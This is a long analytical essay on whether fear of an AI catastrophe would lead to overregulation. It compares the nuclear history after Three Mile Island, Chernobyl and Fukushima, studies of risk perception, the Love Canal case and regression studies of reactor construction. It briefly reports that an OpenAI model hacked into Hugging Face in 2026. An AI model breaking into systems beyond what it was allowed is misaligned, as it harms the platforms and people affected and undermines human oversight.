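# Would fear of AI catastrophe lead to overregulation? The "Chernobyl moment" argument and its critics

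## The argument, its three versions and the terms it uses

Proponents of the "Chernobyl moment" argument hold that fear of catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI) could lead governments to regulate it so heavily that they stall a useful technology. They point to nuclear power, which lost public support and then new construction after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. A Chernobyl moment is an AI accident grave and visible enough to turn the public and governments against the technology. Critics answer that the nuclear history is a poor guide, or that precaution is reasonable when the worst outcome is very bad and nobody knows how likely it is.

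*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* states the argument compactly. Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, published it in March 2025, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, reposted it. President Trump had asked his advisers for an AI Action Plan by July, and press reports suggested that his administration would dismantle the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that evaluates advanced models. The article argues that dismantling the institute would be a mistake for the industry as much as for public safety.

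They warn that the United States must not let "speculative fears" lead to heavy-handed regulation, but also must not dismiss serious risks merely because they are uncertain. In March 2025 they counted AI-assisted bioweapons and large cyberattacks through flaws in AI-written code as speculative risks, meaning harms that people argue are possible but that have not yet occurred at the feared scale. They want the government to keep enough expertise to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They also want it to set up a central system for reporting AI incidents, much as it tracks cybersecurity breaches, and to agree with the companies in advance on who does what in a crisis. This is a form of light-touch oversight, which covers testing, incident reporting and disclosure duties but not licensing or bans.

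The three nuclear accidents behind the argument differed a good deal. At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a reactor partly melted down in March 1979, and nobody died in the accident. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, a reactor exploded in April 1986 and released 400 times as much radiation as the Hiroshima bomb, according to CNAS (2023). Estimates of premature deaths run from hundreds to tens of thousands, and the exclusion zone, twice the size of London, is still largely empty. The Fukushima accident followed an earthquake and tsunami in Japan in March 2011. It and Chernobyl are the only accidents with the top rating on the international scale for nuclear events. Japan's government then halted its plans for new reactors, and Germany later closed all 17 of its reactors.

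American opinion had turned against nuclear power well before Chernobyl. According to Just Security, more than half of the public supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. The accident that turned Americans against it was Three Mile Island, which killed nobody, so the effect of an AI Chernobyl moment may also depend more on how much it frightens people than on how many it kills.

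### Three versions

In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned that an AI "Chernobyl" was coming, as Kennedy reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026). Some writers who use the phrase mean the disaster itself, while others mean the backlash that would follow or the rules that a disaster would finally force through. At least three versions of the argument are in circulation, called here the panic version, the accident version and the disaster-first version.

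In the panic version of the argument, fear leads to heavy rules even without an accident. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made this case in June 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argues that every important new technology sets off a moral panic, a social contagion that persuades people the technology will destroy the world or society. He grants that a panic may start from a legitimate concern, but he objects to how the concern is inflated and how interested parties use it.

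Andreessen's argument relies on what economists call "Baptists and Bootleggers", a term that comes from American Prohibition. Baptists wanted a ban on alcohol out of conviction, and bootleggers wanted it because they profited from selling illegal liquor. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. In his account, sincere campaigners make regulation look morally justified, established firms shape it to keep competitors out, and the public ends up with a cartel. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to rein in banks that were "too big to fail", and notes that those banks are now larger.

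Andreessen aimed the essay at policymakers. He told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) went further and attacked the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay measures against it. He claims that people invented the principle to stop civilian nuclear power, and he calls stopping it perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. 404 Media highlighted his statement that impeding AI "is a form of murder".

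In *Marc Andreessen for the Tough-Guy Techno-Right* (2023), a blogger quotes the passage on precaution and asks whether Andreessen would also object to limits on lead in the air or arsenic in drinking water, or to testing drugs before sale. Presumably he would not. The blogger points out that the dispute is then about how much caution is right in a given case, which is ordinary politics. This is a good reply. Present caution about AI could still be excessive, but anyone who claims it is has to argue from the particulars rather than from a general dislike of precaution.

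The panic version was still in use after the American midterm elections of November 2026, when Jared Whitley warned in a Townhall column of "panic-induced" AI regulations that would entrench the few companies able to afford the paperwork, kill off startups and let China move ahead. He sees the warnings of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as self-promotion by a man well placed to shape the rules he asks for. The harm Whitley describes is partly a loss of competition, while the harm suggested by the nuclear comparison is slower progress. Strict rules could, in principle, cause either one without the other.

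The accident version holds that a disaster would trigger heavy rules, so modest rules now protect the industry as well as the public. This is the main argument of the Just Security article, which says oversight should make a disaster less likely and give officials enough data to write targeted safeguards, rather than blanket restrictions, if one happens anyway. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* made a similar argument in 2024. It urged governments to act within eighteen months because delay could lead to "knee-jerk regulation" that hampers progress and also fails to prevent the risks.

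That window had closed by mid-2026, and by then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted much more than light-touch oversight. He recalls that his company had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, then argues that the risks "are clearly here" and call for binding regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Frontier models would have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do. A reader who fears regulatory creep will see a slippery slope in this change. Amodei says he changed his position because he no longer considers the risks speculative.

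Fear of an accident seems to be common among AI executives. Tangermann, in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, cites reporting by The Economist that they worry about a Chernobyl-style event that could turn the public against the technology. He also quotes Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, who told The Guardian that the Hindenburg disaster "destroyed global interest in airships" and that a similar moment is a real risk for AI. The Hindenburg was a German passenger airship that burned while landing in New Jersey in 1937. Wooldridge's example differs slightly from the nuclear one because he describes a loss of interest, which can end a technology without any new regulation, as passengers and investors go elsewhere. If an AI disaster worked like the Hindenburg, it would be a mistake to blame overregulation for the result.

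In the disaster-first version, the worry is instead that governments will write no serious rules until something terrible happens. Its best-known source is a private remark that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, has repeated in several interviews. An AI company's chief executive, whom Russell does not name, told him that governments will not step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". According to Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the executive regarded this as the best case, because the alternative is that governments stay out and a larger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe comes later. Russell gave NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, a shorter account in which such a disaster would at least get governments to regulate.

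Russell argues that companies would not hold back by themselves because they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone stopped. A chief executive who paused alone would lose his investors and then his job. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said that they would stop if everyone else did, but nobody has arranged for that to happen.

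The remark is weak evidence because it is hearsay about one anonymous executive, and it shows what he expects governments to do, which may differ from what they will do. Nils Gilman, who interviewed Russell, writes in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that the industry's own leadership has concluded that regulation will probably require a mass-casualty event. One executive's private view is not enough to support that claim. The idea also appears in an Open Forum opinion piece, *Could Asimov’s laws avoid an AI Chernobyl?* (2026), which uses "Chernobyl moment" for a disaster that makes people see, too late, that they should have agreed on shared rules.

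Russell and Gilman also tried to picture such an event. Russell suggested an engineered pathogen, or a cyberattack that cuts off a whole country's electricity or shuts down its banks and payment systems for weeks. Most deaths from such a cyberattack would be among people who depend on hospitals and deliveries of medicine. For comparison, he said Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost about a trillion dollars in today's money, while COVID killed 20 million and cost 16 trillion dollars.

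### What each version recommends

The panic version implies that government should hold back. Andreessen accepts one of the five AI risks he discusses, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but he thinks existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI, in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, can deal with it. He wants the United States to build AI as fast as it can, because he thinks the greatest danger is that China gets there first. Whitley also doubts that AI needs any new regulation.

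People who hold the accident version want testing and reporting requirements, which Andreessen would regard as a first step towards worse rules. They treat modest rules as insurance, accepting a small burden now to guard against a larger one later. People who accept the disaster-first version think governments will not adopt such rules while nothing has gone wrong, so they can only prepare rules for the day after a disaster or try to prove the forecast false. Russell reports the executive's pessimism but tries to prove the forecast false. He told NDTV, in *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, that slowing down misses the point and that binding rules should make developers demonstrate safety before release, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines must.

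There are two real disagreements, one about value and one about fact. The Just Security article counts the rules that follow a disaster as part of the damage, while Russell's executive sees them as the one good thing to come out of it. The факtual disagreement is about whether regulation requires an accident, and evidence can bear on it. Andreessen expects fear to produce heavy rules without an accident, while the executive expects no effective rules without one, so they cannot both be right about the same government at the same time.

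An episode in June 2026 fits neither of them well. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes how Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and the US government restricted it within days. The order followed alarming results in tests of the model's ability to mount cyberattacks, and officials lifted it a couple of weeks later, by Gilman's account. The government acted without a Chernobyl, so the executive's forecast looks too strong. The restriction was also brief, which fits poorly with the view that rules made out of fear become entrenched.

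### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the case that fear of AI leads to overregulation runs as follows:

1. A frightening event happens, or a frightening forecast wins wide belief.
2. The public becomes afraid of the technology.
3. Governments respond to the fear with heavy rules.
4. The rules cost innovation: firms delay, restrict or abandon useful products.
5. Society loses more in this way than it would have lost from the harm that the rules avert.

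Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. The public may be afraid but governments may do little, or governments may write rules that firms can follow without much trouble. Small doubts about each step also compound. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first step has happened and each of the other four has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before. The chance that all four follow is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. Someone can therefore find every step plausible and still think the conclusion is more likely false than true.

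The three versions differ in where they start and which steps in this list they accept. Andreessen starts from a forecast and accepts all five steps. The Just Security article starts from an event and adds that light-touch oversight would make the event rarer and the response to it less blunt. Russell's executive doesn't think fear leads to rules unless there has been a disaster. He would also reject the last step, because he thinks the rules would be worth having.

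The last step is where the word "overregulation" earns its meaning. Heavy rules are an overreaction only if their cost exceeds the benefit that people could reasonably have expected from them on the evidence available at the time. In symbols, rules are an overreaction when

C > p × s × H

where C is the cost of the rules, p the probability of the harm without them, s the share of that probability which the rules remove, and H the size of the harm. C includes the opportunity cost, the benefit that people lose when a technology comes late, comes in restricted form or never comes. Take Russell's trillion dollars for Chernobyl as H, and imagine rules that cost 10 billion dollars a year and halve the risk. They pay for themselves if the yearly chance of such an accident is above 2 percent. With his 16 trillion dollars for COVID as H, the threshold falls to about 0.13 percent. (This counts money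 only and leaves out the deaths.) Two people who agree on every cost can therefore disagree about whether a rule is excessive, simply because they have different accidents in mind.

For AI, the main difficulty is estimating the probability, p. Nobody has an agreed figure for it, and people dispute even the list of possible outcomes. This is deep uncertainty, whereas in ordinary uncertainty the odds are known. Andreessen asks those who warn of extinction what observation would prove them wrong, and how anyone would know that danger was near. These are fair questions, but being unable to quantify a harm is no reason to assume it is small.

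### From accidents to forecasts

The reactions to nuclear power that the argument relies on all followed actual accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. They are good but limited evidence for the accident version. They support a conclusion about speculative risk only if forecasts of harm move the public and governments in roughly the way that accidents do.

Andreessen's examples give that premise little support. Dodd-Frank was a response to a financial crisis that had already occurred. The technologies he lists as targets of past panics include electric lighting, cars, radio and the Internet, all of which spread across the world anyway. If those panics are a guide, fear without an accident stops few technologies. His claim that the precautionary principle arose to oppose nuclear power would support the premise better, since it describes resistance before any disaster, but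 he asserts it in the manifesto without argument.

Forecasts may have a weaker effect than accidents. An accident shows that the harm is possible, while a columnist like Whitley can dismiss a forecast as salesmanship. An accident also gives people grounds to raise their estimate of p, so part of what looks like panic after a disaster may be learning, and stricter rules may be the correct response. But a forecast can describe harm of any size. Some AI forecasts include human extinction, which is worse than any reactor accident, and years without a disaster do not refute them, so fear of that sort could last longer than fear of a particular plant. Which tendency is stronger depends on how people and governments behave, and the history of reactors is not enough to settle it.

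Some events of 2026 fall between the two categories. For example, an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The break-in was real and provided evidence about speculative risks, but it did far less harm than the disasters people fear from AI.

Evidence on the missing premise has to come from several sources. One is the record of earlier warnings. It includes false alarms, where governments regulated a risk that turned out to be absent or minor, and missed warnings, where someone flagged a risk early, governments left it alone and it later did serious harm. Counting only one kind would predetermine the answer. The most useful cases for studying the harm done by heavy rules are natural experiments, which are events that change conditions for some people and not for others, such as a sudden reactor shutdown in one region. They let researchers estimate an effect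 without a planned trial.

The timing of regulation also matters, because rules and technologies are both hard to undo. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. People who want to slow AI down can appeal to it because nobody can recall a dangerous system once it has spread, and people who fear overregulation can appeal to it because a licensing regime tends to outlast the worry that produced it.

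## Experiments and surveys on public fear of rare disasters

The argument assumes that a frightening event or forecast makes the public afraid and that governments respond to the fear with heavy rules. Both steps depend on how people judge risk. Psychologists have studied public fear in surveys and experiments since the 1970s, often using nuclear power as an example. The evidence on how fear leads to regulation is mostly case histories, which are weaker evidence because the people who write them choose which cases to include.

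### Why nuclear power frightened people

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked four groups of Americans to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies: members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of an organisation called the Active Club, and experts. According to *Rating the Risks*, participants ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scored the rest relative to it, so a score of 200 meant an item was twenty times as risky.

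The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, above motorcycles and handguns. The Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than the other groups did. Slovic's team compared the scores with the best available estimates of yearly deaths, which they had for 25 of the 30 items. The public's scores matched the deaths only moderately, while the experts' scores matched so closely that the experts seem to have treated "risk" and "deaths per year" as the same thing.

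Fear of a single very bad year explained much or all of the gap for nuclear power. The researchers asked people to estimate the deaths in an average year and how many times higher the figure would be in a disastrous one. Almost 40 percent expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. Slovic's team compared these answers with the Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment which estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. With 100 reactors running, the estimated odds against such an accident in a given year were about two million to one.

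The factor of thirty probably overstates the public's error, because "prompt" deaths leave out people who die of cancer years later, and most people asked about deaths from a disaster would presumably count them. Given the range of estimates for Chernobyl, an answer of 10,000 looks defensible as a guess about how bad an accident could be, but 100,000 still looks too high. The survey also doesn't show how likely people thought the disastrous year was.

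To find out what else explained the scores, the team had people rate each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether people face it voluntarily, whether they can control it and whether it kills immediately or after a delay. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of the scale on every undesirable characteristic. X-rays, which also involve radiation, scored much better. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the team used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions underlying such patterns, and found that two were enough to summarize the ratings. Psychologists usually call them "dread", which covers risks that seem catastrophic, deadly and frightening, and "unknown", which covers risks that seem unfamiliar, delayed or poorly understood.

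Ratings of dread and deadliness, together with the death estimates, predicted the risk scores of the League members and students almost perfectly. None of the nine characteristics predicted the experts' scores. The same people supplied both the ratings and the scores, so the result can't establish that dread caused the high scores. Psychologists disagree about whether dread ratings measure an emotion or a belief about how severe the consequences would be. If dread is largely a belief about severity, calling it irrational assumes without evidence that the belief is unjustified.

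The people who expected 100,000 deaths did so years before Chernobyl, so they were not remembering a reactor accident of that size. They feared a forecast, or at least something they had imagined. This may be the most useful detail for the AI debate, because it gives some support to the idea that speculative risks can frighten people much as accidents do. The reactor history alone could not provide that support. AI would not necessarily get the same scores, though. An AI catastrophe would be unfamiliar, involuntary and deadly, but many people use AI by choice every day, an advantage nuclear power never had.

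Fear also seems to change how beneficial people think a technology is. In a 2000 experiment by Finucane and colleagues, people who learned that a technology was riskier also judged it less beneficial, and people who learned that it was more beneficial judged it less risky. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* describes two larger studies that repeated the experiment and again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit, across three technologies. But a dangerous technology can be very useful, so someone who reasons this way will underestimate the benefits lost by restricting it and will tend to accept rules that are too strict. The same reasoning can lead people who are enthusiastic about a technology to underestimate its danger.

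### What polls can show

A single survey cannot show whether an accident changed anyone's mind. Just Security reports a fall in support for nuclear power, but its two polling figures are about a decade apart, with Three Mile Island somewhere in the middle. They are consistent with an effect of the accident, but also with a decline that began well before 1979. The high risk scores in Slovic's surveys make it plausible that some of the opposition predated the accident. Isolating the accident's effect would require asking similar samples the same question shortly before and shortly after March 1979.

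Polls on AI need the same before-and-after comparison. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and only polls that asked an identically worded question before and after that month could show whether the incident changed public opinion. A single poll taken afterwards could find a high level of worry without showing whether the incident had increased it.

Poll wording is another difficulty. A person who tells a pollster that government should regulate AI may have in mind incident reports, licences or a ban. Majority support for "regulation" is compatible with the light-touch oversight that the accident version recommends, so it doesn't by itself show that people want heavy rules.

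### Probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar then at the University of Chicago, argued that when emotions run high, people can be right that an outcome would be terrible and still pay too little attention to how unlikely it is. In his account, the odds still affect people, but far less than standard theory predicts.

He gives the example of someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900. The expected loss is only 90 cents, so this is very cautious, but a dislike of risk alone could explain it. If the same person would also pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of the same loss, where the expected loss is less than a cent, then the probability is no longer affecting the decision.

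The effect on regulation could be large. In the earlier example, an accident would cost a trillion dollars and rules would halve the risk. Those rules are worth up to 5 billion dollars a year if the yearly chance of an accident is 1 percent, but only up to 50 million if it is 1 in 10,000. A voter who feels the same about both chances will support the same rules in both cases, and could be paying a hundred times too much when the chance is lower.

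Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, offered a theory of why this happens. Economists often assume that people value a gamble by multiplying the value of the outcome, v(x), by a weight that depends on its probability, w(p). In expected utility theory, the weight is just the probability. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe actual behaviour, people give small chances too much weight and react weakly to changes in the middle of the range. Both theories assume that the weight doesn't depend on the outcome. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed instead that the distortion is greater for outcomes that stir strong feelings. A slight chance of something frightening already feels serious, so raising the chance adds little.

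Researchers compared what people would pay to avoid a small or a near-certain chance of an electric shock with what they would pay to avoid a loss of money. The size of the chance mattered relatively little when the outcome stirred emotion. In a similar test with prizes, people preferred an emotionally neutral prize when they were sure to get it, but an emotionally rich one when the chance of winning was low.

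The finding about prizes did not replicate. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that a large project called Many Labs 2 repeated the test in 2018 and found a slight effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.08, where 0.2 is conventionally called small). Many Labs 2 did not repeat the shock experiment, the one that resembles fear of a disaster. But both results came from the same theory, so the failure of one is a reason to be less confident in the other.

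Later experiments on frightening outcomes found similar results. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) asked people what they would pay to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk varied tenfold, but the amounts people offered did not vary with it. They also asked how much money people would want to accept a painful but not dangerous shock, and people wanted the same amount for a 1 percent chance of the shock as for a certain one. Reason's *Fear Factor*, a magazine account of the work, adds that students would pay four times as much to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after hearing an emotional story about cancer. So emotion may both raise the amount people would pay and make it less sensitive to the odds.

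Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that governments neglect probability too, because officials are prone to the same error and face pressure from the public. Their examples are shark attacks, terrorism, the pesticide Alar and the Love Canal waste site. Since these are all cases where they think governments overreacted, they can show that overreaction happens but not how often. The experiments don't show how often either, because saying what you would pay for your own safety is different from voting for a law.

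Sunstein cites a study in which frequent air travellers were willing to pay less and wait less than other people to reduce a small risk of a crash, presumably because they would have to pay and wait on every trip. He infers that people pay more attention to probability when they can see what they would lose by ignoring it. If that holds for AI, demand for heavy rules should be weaker among people whose work already depends on the technology.

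A more basic problem with applying these results to AI is that researchers told participants the odds, so ignoring them was a clear mistake, but nobody can tell the public the odds of an AI catastrophe. Sunstein concluded in an earlier essay, *The Laws of Fear* (2001), that sensible law will follow statistical evidence rather than ordinary people's judgments. That is reasonable advice about arsenic, but there are no statistics to follow for an AI catastrophe. In a note to the later essay, Sunstein concedes that people who cannot assign probabilities might do well to focus on the worst case. The experiments therefore can't show that people who fear AI are making a mistake.

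### How fear spread at Love Canal

Probability neglect concerns individual judgment. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) sought to explain how millions of people come to share the same fear at the same time. They started from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, people who voice a fear make the danger easier for others to call to mind, and some of those others then voice it too, which spreads the fear further.

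Their main case is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 a chemical company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of waste, covered it and sold it to the local school board for a dollar. A school and more than 200 houses were then built in the area. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed, and newspapers began to carry stories of burnt children and black sludge. Official tests found low levels of carcinogens in some basements. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed this in early 1978 but said the levels were not threatening and the water was safe to drink.

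Most residents could not interpret the test results, so they relied on each other. Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade and illustrate it with a group of friends. Ames says that a dump is dangerous, and Barr believes it because Ames does. Cotton believes it because two people agree, and Douglas because three do. Entin then counts four opinions, although three of them are copies. It is sensible to learn from others when you know little yourself, but a group of people doing so can become very confident on very little evidence.

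Campaigners can speed up this process. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, went door to door, became president of the homeowners' association and later took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. Kuran and Sunstein call such people "availability entrepreneurs" and think many of them sincerely believe what they say. The sincere ones are closer to Andreessen's Baptists than to his bootleggers.

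People who doubted the danger had reasons to keep quiet, which led to what Kuran and Sunstein call a reputational cascade. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency. The governor, who faced a close re-election race and residents shouting that he was a murderer, agreed to move 239 families, and President Carter also declared an emergency. Within days some scientists signalled that people were exaggerating the danger, but anyone who said so publicly risked being accused of joining a cover-up. As doubters fell silent, public talk became more one-sided, which made the danger look better established than it was.

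In 1980 someone leaked a study, not yet reviewed, that had found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. Other scientists later discredited it. In May residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. In polls from the time, 80 percent of Americans favoured prompt federal action to find and clean up abandoned waste sites. Congress passed the Superfund law that year with $1.6 billion for five years, and had allocated $13.6 billion by 1994.

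In this case, fear does seem to have led to a law, even though no deaths had been proven. However, the EPA had begun drafting a law on waste sites before the story broke in 1978. Kuran and Sunstein think the publicity was crucial to its passage, which is plausible, but officials already had the plan that the fear helped advance.

Kuran and Sunstein cite follow-up studies that found no abnormal health trends among residents, and they say it remains unproven that the site ever posed a significant risk. That does not rule out a significant risk, so it leaves open whether the fear was mistaken. Their account also draws mainly on Gibbs's own books and on one by Aaron Wildavsky, whose verdict on the Alar scare was scathing. They say they chose their cases because they illustrate the theory well. This is a fair way to explain a mechanism, but it doesn't show how many frightening stories die out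 without producing a law.

In the Alar case, by contrast, consumers did most of the damage, as Wooldridge's airship comparison would suggest. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that Alar, a pesticide farmers used on apples, would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The EPA put the figure at one in 111,000, but by then demand for apples had collapsed. The manufacturer withdrew Alar from the American market before regulators had banned it, apparently to avoid a costly legal fight with them.

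Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls Kuran and Sunstein's theory of availability cascades the most important idea he has come across in twenty years. The theory fits the panic version of the argument well, but it is less one-sided than that use suggests. Kuran and Sunstein think cascades often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They also note that companies run availability campaigns too, and that critics of environmental rules point to past scares that wasted money, just as campaigners invoke "another Three Mile Island". The claim that AI will follow the same path as nuclear power also uses a vivid example that comes easily to mind.

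### Disasters nobody can remember

If people judge risks by the examples they can recall, they should worry too little about disasters that have never happened. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls this neglect the "tragedy of the uncommons". Insurance purchases offer indirect evidence. Sunstein reports that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy flood insurance if there has been no recent flood. The share of people with earthquake cover rises sharply after an earthquake, then declines steadily as memories fade. Sunstein adds that probability neglect can make people treat a real risk as if it did not exist. Kuran and Sunstein argue that cascades can also spread unfounded calm and leave a serious danger unregulated.

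These findings fit the disaster-first version better than the panic version, since they suggest that the public will not demand serious rules for AI until something terrible has happened. Slovic's respondents are an exception, because they greatly feared a reactor disaster that had no precedent. Perhaps the atomic bomb helped them imagine one. People have no similar historical image of an AI catastrophe, though they have seen many invented ones in films, and nobody can say with confidence whether this will make them more or less fearful.

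The evidence also conflicts on how long fear lasts. Earthquake insurance suggests that it fades within years, but a 1987 EPA study found that Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, seven years after Superfund became law. This may be because a family with earthquake insurance pays the premium itself and can reconsider every year, whereas few people noticed what Superfund cost them. The losses from heavy AI rules would probably also go unnoticed, because people rarely miss a product that never reached the market.

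## Statistics on reactor building after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Chernobyl quickly turned some people against nuclear power. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, cite Finnish surveys in which favourable opinion fell from 35 to 22 percent immediately after the accident, while unfavourable opinion rose from 32 to 44 percent. A 1987 referendum led Italy to close its nuclear plants and prohibit new ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes this as the most direct case of Chernobyl's effect on nuclear power.

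But Italy had only four plants, and the argument about AI depends on the more general claim that accidents stopped countries from building reactors they would otherwise have built. Three relevant statistical studies all find that Chernobyl reduced construction, but they differ on Three Mile Island, the size of the effects and when the decline began.

### The 72 and 90 percent figures

The largest effects cited come from a Just Security article on AI's Chernobyl moment. It associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide and says countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before. The article attributes the 72 percent figure to "statistical analysis" and names no study for either figure.

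The most likely source of the two percentages is *Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann, 2012), which studied why countries build nuclear plants and concluded that major accidents substantially reduce the probability that they do. This is a guess from the wording, since the paper's abstract contains neither percentage. Fuhrmann used records from 1965 to 2000 for 129 countries, most of which never built a reactor. According to *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013), he used a logit model in which Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both had a significant effect.

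A logit model estimates the probability, p, that something happens, here that a country builds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a possible influence, such as national income, dependence on imported energy, or whether the year comes after a given accident. Each b measures how much that influence shifts the odds when the others stay the same.

If the two percentages do come from such a model, they describe the chance that a country builds, not the number of reactors it builds. If a country had a 10 percent chance of building in any given year, a 72 percent fall would reduce that chance to 2.8 percent, and a 90 percent fall would reduce it to 1 percent. The model has only two outcomes, building and not building, so a country that starts one reactor counts the same as a country that starts six. Most readers would take "a 72 percent decline in construction" to mean 72 percent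 fewer reactors, which a logit model can't show.

A variable that switches on after Three Mile Island in 1979 and stays on also picks up everything else that changed at about that time, unless the model accounts for it separately. Just Security writes only that Three Mile Island was "associated with" the 72 percent decline, but many readers will take this as cause and effect.

Fuhrmann found that accidents mattered most in democracies and in countries that had not already invested in nuclear energy. The United States was a democracy with more reactors than any other country, so his results don't give a clear prediction for the country that matters most to the AI argument.

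### An effect of Chernobyl but not of Three Mile Island

Csereklyei, an economist, measured how much reactor capacity countries began to build each year, in megawatts. Her data cover 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She estimated this equation:

log S = b₀ + b₁ log S′ + b₂ log E′ + b₃ LUC + b₄ TMI + b₅ CHER + country effect

S is the capacity on which construction started that year, S′ is the same figure for the year before, and E′ is the previous year's energy consumption. TMI, CHER and LUC mark the years in which the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Lucens might have had an effect. Lucens was a Swiss reactor that had a serious accident in 1969. The country effect allows for lasting differences between countries.

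For Three Mile Island the coefficient was −0.02, which is effectively zero. For Chernobyl it was −0.82 and highly significant. Because the equation is in logarithms, this means that new capacity was about 56 percent lower than it would have been without the accident (e^−0.82 ≈ 0.44). Csereklyei mistakenly reads the coefficient as meaning that countries would have had 82 percent more new capacity without the accident. When she allowed for a general downward trend over time, the coefficient shrank to −0.54, which implies a reduction in new capacity of about 42 percent.

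Even these numbers are rough. In at least half of her observations, a country started no reactors. Because zero has no logarithm, she added one megawatt to every figure. The size of the estimated effect depends partly on that choice, so the direction of the Chernobyl effect is more trustworthy than any percentage.

Results vary widely by country. In the United States, Three Mile Island had a very large negative effect that lasted until the data end in 2009, while Chernobyl had none. Chernobyl's effect ended by 1995 in China, 1999 in India and 2005 in South Korea, and Japan shows no negative effect. The effect lasted to the end of the data in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Mexico, South Africa and France, though by the mid-1980s France already got about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors and had little reason to build many more. Csereklyei found no pattern between a country's distance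 from Chernobyl and how long its reaction lasted.

These country results need caution because of how Csereklyei obtained them. She didn't know how long each accident's effect lasted, so for each country she tried every combination of durations, 30,504 regressions in all, and kept the one that fitted best. A search that large will often find an effect that is really a coincidence. Csereklyei calls some of the results highly questionable, including one in which the small Swiss accident held back construction in China for decades. The Finnish result is also odd, because the procedure attributes the country's long pause in building to Three Mile Island, although Finnish support for nuclear power fell sharply after Chernobyl.

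Italy shows no significant effect of Chernobyl on construction starts, though it is supposedly the clearest case. This is probably because Italy was starting few reactors anyway, so the referendum that followed had little new construction to stop. The referendum did close working plants, but a count of construction starts doesn't include closures.

Csereklyei also left out plants that their owners abandoned during construction after Three Mile Island, because data on them were limited. Such abandonment is one of the main ways an accident could reduce reactor building, so her study probably understates the effect of Three Mile Island, particularly in the United States. She cites an estimate that American utilities cancelled nearly 100 reactor orders after the accident.

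Her account of Sweden shows why dramatic political decisions are a poor substitute for construction data. After Three Mile Island, Sweden held a referendum, and the government decided to phase out nuclear power by 2010. It then let operators load fuel into new plants and build more. At the end of 2010, about two-thirds of Sweden's plants were still running. Chernobyl brought immense public pressure, but the governing coalition did not speed up the phase-out. In terms of the five-step argument, Sweden had the fear and announced the rule, but the rule had little effect for decades.

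### A slowdown concentrated in democracies

In a preliminary paper, Makarin and colleagues measured how much the number of operating reactors changed from year to year in each of the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear plant. They then compared the average change before Chernobyl with the average afterwards.

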